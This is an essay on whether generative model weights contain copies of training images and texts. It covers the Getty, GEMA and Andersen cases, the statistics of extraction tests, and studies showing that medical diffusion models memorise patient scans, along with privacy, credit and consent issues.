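Getty had a narrow success on trade marks. The previews on its websites carry a translucent grey band with the name Getty Images or iStock. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned this band from the training pictures and sometimes reproduced it in new images. In an internal message from March 2023, a Stability employee mentioned getting "watermarks and furniture" 20% of the time. The court found infringement, which Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as limited and historic. The infringement concerned only versions 1.x and 2.x, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

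A generated watermark is good evidence that the training data included watermarked pictures. It doesn't show that the model copied the photograph underneath, because the same watermark appears on millions of Getty's pictures. In a copying test, the watermark would be a partial copy with no identifiable source image. Trade mark law concerns the use of the sign, so Getty did not need to find a source.

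Both sides sought permission to appeal. The judge let Getty challenge her ruling on the weights but refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. Stability would therefore have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge thought the point about infringing copies could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. She also had the order state that Getty had withdrawn its primary copyright case and that she had not ruled on it, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

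The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment had been reported by early December. If Getty wins on its original argument, a model trained abroad on unlicensed pictures could be an infringing copy in the UK even if it never reproduces any of them. Extraction tests would then be irrelevant to whether the model is an infringing copy. If Getty loses because the weights never contained its photographs, another copyright owner could still try to prove that the weights contain a particular memorised picture.

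### GEMA v. OpenAI

The Munich case was about the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA, which licenses music in Germany, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA against OpenAI. It found two reproductions of song lyrics, one in the model and one in the answer to the user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that the model held the lyrics only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to the law firm CMS, it was enough that the model could produce them in recognisable form. Osborne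 Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), citing the court's press release, reports that the prompts were simple.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in German copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because they no longer serve any analysis. According to Hogan Lovells, the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, so the decision affects where the company can keep its model weights as well as what its chatbot may answer. Lemley and Cooper note that the decision is under appeal.

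In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction far beyond its purpose, because the memorisation was an incidental result of training. It is fair to consider whether a developer meant to keep a work when deciding what training the law should allow. Intent matters less to whether the model contains the work, since a photocopier that accidentally keeps a scan still has the scan.

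The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA claimed that specific works were in the model, and the Munich court agreed, whereas Getty made no such claim. The courts also applied different laws, and European law defines reproduction broadly. The Munich court's reasoning would apply to an image generator that returns a recognisable photograph from a simple prompt, though English courts don't have to follow it.

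### Andersen v. Stability AI

In the United States, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability and other companies in 2023. They first argued that Stable Diffusion was itself a derivative work, or adaptation, of the pictures used to train it. The court dismissed that claim. Lemley and Cooper explain that a derivative work must be substantially similar to the original in its protected expression, so a model isn't a derivative work of a picture just because it was trained on it.

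The artists then filed a new complaint that quoted Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive at the time. Mostaque had said the company took 100 terabytes of data, about two billion images, and "squished it down" to a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let copyright claims over the model go ahead. He held that storing the works as mathematical representations did not bar the claims at that early stage. A court assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the artists still have to prove theirs. Cooper and Lemley, who has represented defendants in the case, write that no US court has yet confronted whether a model is a copy.

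### Learned patterns or stored pictures?

The strongest technical argument against finding copies in the weights is how small the weights are. Thomas Brox, Stability's expert in the Getty case, compared the 220 terabytes of LAION-5B with the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in early versions of Stable Diffusion. The dataset is about 64,000 times as large. The weights average about 1.5 bytes for each of the 2.32 billion pictures with English captions, which is far too little to store a picture.

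The model file is too small to contain all the training pictures, but it may still contain a few. On Mostaque's figures, an average training picture takes up about 50 kilobytes. The 107 near-copies that Carlini and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion would need about 5 megabytes, less than 0.2% of the file. The average space per picture in the file is misleading because a model doesn't use its weights equally for every picture.

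A model may contain a copy even if nothing in it looks like an image file. The program that opens a JPEG has to calculate the pixel colours, because the file doesn't list them. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method", so that people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The US Copyright Office has said that because weights are fixed in this sense, anything they contain is a fixed copy too. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cites no case for this. The Office's statement also leaves open what the weights contain.

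They suggest considering how much the user has to put in to get the work out. Microsoft Word contains every letter of *Hamlet*, but someone who wants to read the play in Word has to type it first. A file name, by contrast, retrieves a whole document. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" works much more like a file name, because it contains no information about the pose, the background or the light in the photograph.

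Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional view, under which a model contains a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out. In their examples, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B produced the 304-page first Harry Potter novel with a 99.2% match when given a short passage from its opening. The same method produced no passages close to the original text of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in the training data. Other works fall between these two cases and come out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper doubt that the law would say the model contains copies of these works, because it would then also have to contain all the other texts that it might have produced.

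Suppose a developer trains a model on three photographs without permission. The model never reproduces the first, reproduces the second once in 1,000 tries, and reproduces the third nearly every time. Each argument gives a different set of answers to whether the weights are, or contain, an infringing copy:

| | Never | Once in 1,000 tries | Nearly every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training made unlicensed copies (Getty) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
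| Weights hold only learned patterns | No | No | No |
| Whatever comes out must be stored | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Straightforward to extract | No | Probably not | Yes |

The second row is hard to defend for the third photograph, because saying that the model has learned only patterns explains little if one of the patterns is a complete photograph. The third row fits the technical evidence best, but it would make a developer liable for a picture that hardly anyone could get the model to produce. The functional view avoids this problem, but its boundary is unclear, as the example in the middle column shows.

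### How many tries are too many?

Suppose an evaluator makes 500 pictures from one prompt, each with a new random seed, and 10 of them are near-copies of the same photograph. The estimated chance of a copy is 2% per try. The chance of getting at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The chance of getting at least one copy in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, so a picture that is missing from 98% of the results is still fairly easy to obtain. This estimate is uncertain. Finding 10 copies in 500 tries is compatible with a true rate from about 1.1% to 3.6%, so the chance in 100 tries could be anywhere from 67% to 98%.

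At five seconds per picture, the effort varies enormously with the rate:

| Chance per try | At least one copy in 100 tries | Tries for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost 100% | 14 | About a minute |
| 2% | 87% | 149 | 12 minutes |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 | 4 hours |
| One in a million | 0.01% | About 3 million | 173 days |

If anyone can extract a photograph from a model in 12 minutes, it would be odd to say that the photograph isn't in the model. Calling the extraction in the last row straightforward would be almost as odd. The table suggests no natural boundary between these cases, and faster computers would shorten all the times.

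The number of tries needed to produce a copy also doesn't measure how hard the copy is to recognise. If 2% of outputs are copies, someone who has never seen the photograph could notice that about 10 of 500 pictures are nearly the same. If only 0.1% are copies, a thousand tries would give about one. The photographer could spot it at once, but a stranger probably couldn't, because nothing would distinguish it from the other 999 pictures. A court that asks whether extraction is straightforward should therefore specify whether it means for someone who knows the photograph or for someone who has never seen it.

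Image generators create a further difficulty. A search may take four hours to find a copy, but once the evaluator publishes the seed, anyone who reuses it with the same prompt and settings should get the copy on the first try, in five seconds. Language models raise a similar problem. Lemley and Cooper report that a method without randomness can often retrieve a passage almost word for word even when its estimated probability is only 0.1%.

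Even when someone had to search for the seed that produces a copy, the seed contributes very little of the picture. Singling out one successful seed in 1,000 takes about 10 yes-or-no answers, or 10 bits of information, and one in a million takes about 20. A 50-kilobyte photograph has 400,000 bits. Nearly all the content of even a rare copy of a detailed picture must therefore come from the weights, though a lucky seed might be enough to produce a plain blue sky.

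How often a copy appears is therefore a good measure of how easily people can get a picture, but a poor measure of whether the weights encode it. If the legal concern is unauthorised access to works, it makes sense to measure effort using ordinary settings, prompts that don't describe the picture in detail, and a searcher who doesn't already have it. By that standard, the model would contain the 2% photograph but not the one-in-a-million photograph. The 0.1% case would depend on whether others had published a way to find it.

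Lemley and Cooper themselves find the functional view unsatisfying as policy. According to a summary by Writers Bloc, a company that tracks unauthorised use of journalism, they would prefer to judge models by their outputs. Courts could do this by treating copies that nobody can extract as too trivial to matter. For image generators, this would leave much the same pictures at issue as the functional view does, because someone would still have to decide what counts as extractable.

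### What an extraction test proves in court

A successful test can prove that a particular version of a model encodes a particular picture. In their experiments on books, Lemley and Cooper consider one success in 1,000 tries strong evidence of memorisation, because they checked that the matches weren't due to chance. Tests on images need a similar check.

Defendants may argue that the extraction method created the picture. Lemley and Cooper discuss a comparison with brain scans, from which a separate program can reconstruct roughly what a person saw. They reply that extraction involves no separate program, since the tested model produces the work itself. This reply is convincing when the evaluator uses only a prompt and a seed, but less so when the evaluator trains the model further before testing it, because the weights are then no longer those the developer distributed.

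The proof also applies only to the extracted picture. Extracting the Lotz portrait is not evidence that Stable Diffusion contains any of Getty's photographs. When the outputs share a template, the test shows that the model contains the repeated sofa and wall, but not the artwork that changes each time. A court would still have to decide whether the repeated part contains enough of the photographer's own expression.

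A court can check a successful extraction more easily than most expert evidence. The evaluator can hand over the prompt, seed, settings and a file hash that identifies the exact weights, and the other side's expert can run the model. Small differences in hardware or software can change the result, so the evaluator should also record both.

A failed extraction test proves much less, even with full access to the weights, and Lemley and Cooper expect later methods to extract more. Under the functional view, a model could therefore come to contain a copy in the legal sense years after its release, without any change to its weights. Even careful testing by the developer could not have ruled this out.

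## Privacy, credit and consent

A copied picture can wrong someone even if a court finds that neither the model nor its output infringes copyright. It can violate the privacy of the person it shows, or lead to plagiarism if someone presents another person's work as new. The developer may also have trained on the picture without the consent of its creator or the people in it.

Image generators can raise problems of privacy, credit and consent without infringing copyright. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on scans it owns the rights to. If the generator reproduces a patient's scan, the hospital hasn't infringed copyright, but the patient's illness may become known. An illustrator who sells a generated near-copy of Hokusai's *Great Wave* as an original design doesn't infringe copyright either, because the print is in the public domain, but takes credit for Hokusai's composition. And a shop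 that owns the rights to a photograph of someone wearing a T-shirt can license it for training a generator, although that person agreed only to help sell the T-shirt.

### Plagiarism and infringement

In *Aspirational Attribution*, law professor Frye (2026) describes plagiarism as essentially unattributed copying. Naming the photographer of a copied image therefore avoids plagiarism but doesn't replace a licence. A company that buys all the rights to a drawing can copy it legally, but an employee who claims to have drawn it is still plagiarising.

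Plagiarism can also involve ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Critics often call generative AI a "plagiarism machine". In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, Lemley and Ouellette reply that its outputs rarely infringe copyright, though they accept that it gets its ideas from somewhere and is bad at identifying the source. They want academic norms and sanctions to deal with this, not the law. Frye agrees that plagiarism shouldn't be a legal offence, and adds that scholars hardly ever explain why it is wrong. A copying test can help with complaints about a reused picture, but it can't trace an idea that the model has drawn in a new way.

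### What came out of Stable Diffusion

Of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Another 17% showed products for sale, 14% were logos or posters, and the remaining 11% or so were other art and graphics.

The small share of art is weak evidence that models seldom memorise it, because the search favoured heavily repeated images. A celebrity's press portrait may appear on hundreds of websites, while an illustrator's drawing may appear on only one.

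A generator reveals little when it reproduces a portrait that a politician chose to publish, but some pictures are online by mistake. Carlini and colleagues note that LAION's data includes several patients' medical images, which nobody meant to release. Such a picture was already public, but a generator could show it to people who weren't looking for it, and could keep doing so after the website that hosted it had removed it.

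About 35% of the extracted images carried an explicit notice restricting their use. Another 61% had no explicit notice, but the terms of the websites that hosted them may have protected them. The remaining 4% or so included several pictures under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and even sell a picture if they credit the author, link to the licence and say what they changed.

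The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz has this licence. Stable Diffusion returned the portrait without the credit or the link, so a user who published it would break the licence without knowing the licence existed. The photographer had already agreed to free copying, and credit was one of the few conditions.

### Diffusion models trained on patient scans

Hospitals can rarely share scans, so researchers have proposed training a generator on them and sharing the images it generates instead. This protects patients only if those images are not copies of the scans.

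In *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) compared a diffusion model with StyleGAN, an older type of generator. They trained both on brain scans and chest X-rays, generated 1,000 pictures with each trained model, and found the training image that correlated most strongly with each picture. With brain scans from 313 patients, these correlations averaged 0.985 for the diffusion model and 0.930 for StyleGAN. With 1,195 patients, they averaged 0.957 and 0.919. For X-rays, the averages were 0.879 and 0.838 with 1,300 training images, and 0.853 and 0.844 with 5,216. Any two brain scans look fairly similar, so even 0.930 doesn't necessarily indicate a copy, but in all four comparisons the diffusion model's pictures were closer on average to the training data.

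Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, counted the copies. They trained diffusion models on four sets of scans and generated as many scans as there were in each training set. To find copies, they trained a descriptor to recognise rotated, flipped and slightly altered versions of a scan. They set the threshold so that only 5% of training scans had a match that close among real scans the generator had never seen. The table shows their results for the models that radiologists rated best overall:

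| Scans | Number in training | Training scans memorised | Generated scans that were copies | Copies with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 76.3% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 61.5% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.4% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 7.3% |

On average, the diffusion models memorised 37.2% of their training scans, and 68.7% of the scans they generated were copies. These rates are far higher than any for Stable Diffusion, probably because the training sets were so small and the models were trained on each scan thousands of times.

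False alarms explain only a small part of the result. Dar and colleagues' check flagged 32.6% of the training X-rays as memorised. When they ran it on X-rays that the generator had not trained on, it wrongly flagged 5.9%. Two experts then graded 50 of the detected X-ray copies. Both rejected only six, but one expert rated six of the remaining copies as exact and the second rated 13 as exact. The rest lacked small details, such as fine blood vessels.

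The last column of the table shows results for models trained on scans with random flips or rotations of up to five degrees. For X-rays, this reduced the share of memorised training images to 5.6%, about the same as the false alarm rate, so few of the remaining matches may be real. It helped much less with the knee and coronary scans, and it made the brain scans look unrealistic.

A larger training set lowers the share of patients at risk, but not necessarily their number. When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray set from 5,000 to 20,000 images and showed the model each image equally often, the memorised share fell from about 54% to 18%, while the count rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Some of that rise may be false alarms, which became more common as the number of generated images grew. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026)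 found that models trained on a collection of small medical images switched from copying to producing new images at around 5,000 training images. That size isn't safe in general, since copying also occurred with 10,000 X-rays.

### The same patient in a different picture

A generated scan can identify someone without copying any particular scan. Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *CheXGenBench*, using a network that estimates the probability that two chest X-rays come from the same patient. They tested 11 text-to-image models, most of which they had trained further on 237,388 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a research collection of X-rays and radiologists' reports. For each of 2,000 training captions, they generated ten images, scored each against the X-ray paired with that caption, and kept the highest score.

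Depending on the model, between 10% and 25% of the captions produced a score above 0.85, which Dutt and colleagues treat as high risk. Several models had average scores close to 0.59, the average for two real X-rays of the same patient. They conclude that synthetic X-rays give a "false sense of anonymization".

That comparison probably overstates the average risk, because it compares the best match from ten generated pictures with ordinary pairs of real ones. The researchers also don't report how often X-rays of two different patients score above 0.85, so readers can't tell how many of the alarms are false. Their finding that pictures showing disease scored higher than healthy ones is more useful, because an average over all patients would hide it. According to Imperial College London, a study led by Moritz Knolle raised a similar concern that standard privacy evaluations could overlook serious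 risks to individual patients, particularly those from underrepresented groups.

Removing patients' names doesn't prevent memorisation and may even add to it. In the MIMIC-CXR reports, a row of underscores replaces details that could identify a patient. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, measured how strongly each report pulled a generator towards a fixed picture, and labelled the top 1% as memorised. In those reports, the underscores contributed more to this pull than any other token. Deleting them from the prompt or replacing them with random words hardly made the pictures more varied.

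This rule would classify the top 1% of any list as memorised, and Dutt compared the generated pictures with one another instead of with the training X-rays. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the underscores affect the output than that 1% of the reports lead to copies. Dutt recommends that people who prepare such datasets vary the marker.

### Can a hospital release synthetic scans as anonymous?

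*Pioneering new paths* calls it a common misconception that synthetic data is inherently private. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that releases a brain scan generator. A user asks for a scan "with mild motion artifact", without naming a patient, and gets a near-replica of a real person's scan.

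A scan without a name reveals little by itself, but it can expose a patient if someone links it to other information, such as an older scan of the same person or the fact that all the training scans came from a tumour clinic. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that re-identified people from their brain anatomy with 100% accuracy. Re-identification doesn't require an exact copy, so a copying test for medical images should also count scans in which some details have changed but the anatomy is still recognisable.

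Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a scan is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a particular person, even without a name. In the United States, hospitals commonly treat health data as de-identified once they have removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided they know of no way to identify someone from what remains. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that evidence of copying could cast doubt on whether a hospital meets this second condition, although the law is unsettled. A hospital might then be in a weaker legal position after testing its generator than before, which could discourage testing.

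Hospitals can filter generated pictures before releasing them. *Enabling Competitive Performance of Medical Imaging with Diffusion Model-generated Images* (2023) keeps only pictures that differ from every real one by at least a set amount. That guarantee depends on how difference is measured, since a rotated copy can be far from its source in pixel values. It also covers only a fixed batch of pictures. If the hospital releases the generator, anyone can make new, unfiltered pictures.

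Differential privacy formally guarantees a limit on how much any one training image can influence the finished model. According to *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), it typically makes the images worse, which matters a great deal if they will be used to train doctors or diagnostic software. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (2026) still describes keeping identifiable patterns out of synthetic scans as an open problem. On this evidence, a hospital shouldn't call synthetic scans anonymous just because a generator made them. It should first compare them with the training scans and publish the comparison's error rates.

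### The user who doesn't know

Somepalli and colleagues warn that diffusion models might reproduce training data "without notice". A user who asks for a poster and gets a copy can't tell this from the image alone. Even a careful user has few ways to check. Trying other seeds or running a reverse image search may reveal a copy, but neither method is reliable, and a search engine can't find a hospital scan that was never put online.

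If plagiarism just means copying without attribution, a designer who publishes such a poster has plagiarised, though not dishonestly. It therefore seems fair to expect a correction once someone points out the source, and to blame only people who ignored a warning or asked for the copied work by name.

The developer is in the best position to run the check, because it has the training data and can compute the descriptors once and reuse them for every search. It could block a close match or show the user the likely source. Showing the source would also help with credit, although the matching file may be someone else's repost of the author's work. If the training data is private, such as medical images, the developer should block the picture without showing the match, because showing it would expose the patient again.

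With an open model, the developer can't see what people generate on their own computers. It can test the model before release and, if the training data is public, give users a way to search it, as the developers of Stable Diffusion did. After that, much of the responsibility falls on whoever builds a product with the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues divide responsibility similarly under the GDPR. The company that trains and releases a medical generator is responsible for preventing memorisation, and a separate company that offers it as a service may also be responsible for the outputs. People who only use the generator usually aren't responsible, unless they pass the data on.

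### A defect to repair or a wrong in the training?

Developers tend to see copying as a rare defect that better training will mostly remove. The drop in copied X-rays from 54.5% to 7.3% supports this view, and OpenAI found no copies in 50,000 generations after it removed duplicates from DALL·E 2's training data. Critics can reply that these fixes are incomplete. Templates often survive deduplication, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that neither deduplication nor differential privacy gave an acceptable balance between privacy and quality.

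Many artists have a more basic objection, that the developer took their work without asking. They see a copy as evidence of this, and think a filter only hides the evidence. If the training is wrong because the artists didn't consent, it would be just as wrong if the generator never copied anything.

Defenders of the training can accept that last point and use it to support their own side. A generator trained entirely on licensed photographs could memorise some of them, so copying doesn't show that the developer lacked permission. They can add that human artists study other people's pictures without asking. The artists' best answer is that no human studies billions of pictures and then sells substitutes for them at almost no cost per picture.

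Both views can be right because they are about different wrongs. Better engineering can reduce exposure and unwitting plagiarism, and copying tests can measure the improvement. But whether developers need consent is a moral and political question that would remain even if generators never copied.

### Publishing what a test extracts

Researchers who extract a private picture have to decide whether to print it. Readers can't judge a supposed copy without seeing both the generated image and the original, but printing them exposes the private picture again. Carlini and colleagues printed only pictures of public figures who had knowingly put them online. They also sent the paper to the developers of the large models before publication, so that the developers could consider safeguards. Because Imagen's training data was partly private, they printed none of the 23 images they extracted from the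 model, so outsiders can't check those matches.

The precautions listed in the paper don't include asking the people in the photographs for permission. That is defensible for the Lotz portrait, because its licence permits reprinting and the paper credits it, but it would be much harder to defend reprinting the face of someone who had modelled a T-shirt for an online shop.

Prompts can be sensitive too. Dutt published a list of the memorised MIMIC-CXR prompts so that others could test ways of preventing copying, but anyone with a suitable generator could also use the list to look for patients' X-rays. Advance warning helps a company that can add a filter to its own service, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. For medical models, it would be safer to publish the method and error rates, and share the prompts and matched scans only with researchers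 who already have permission to see the training data.
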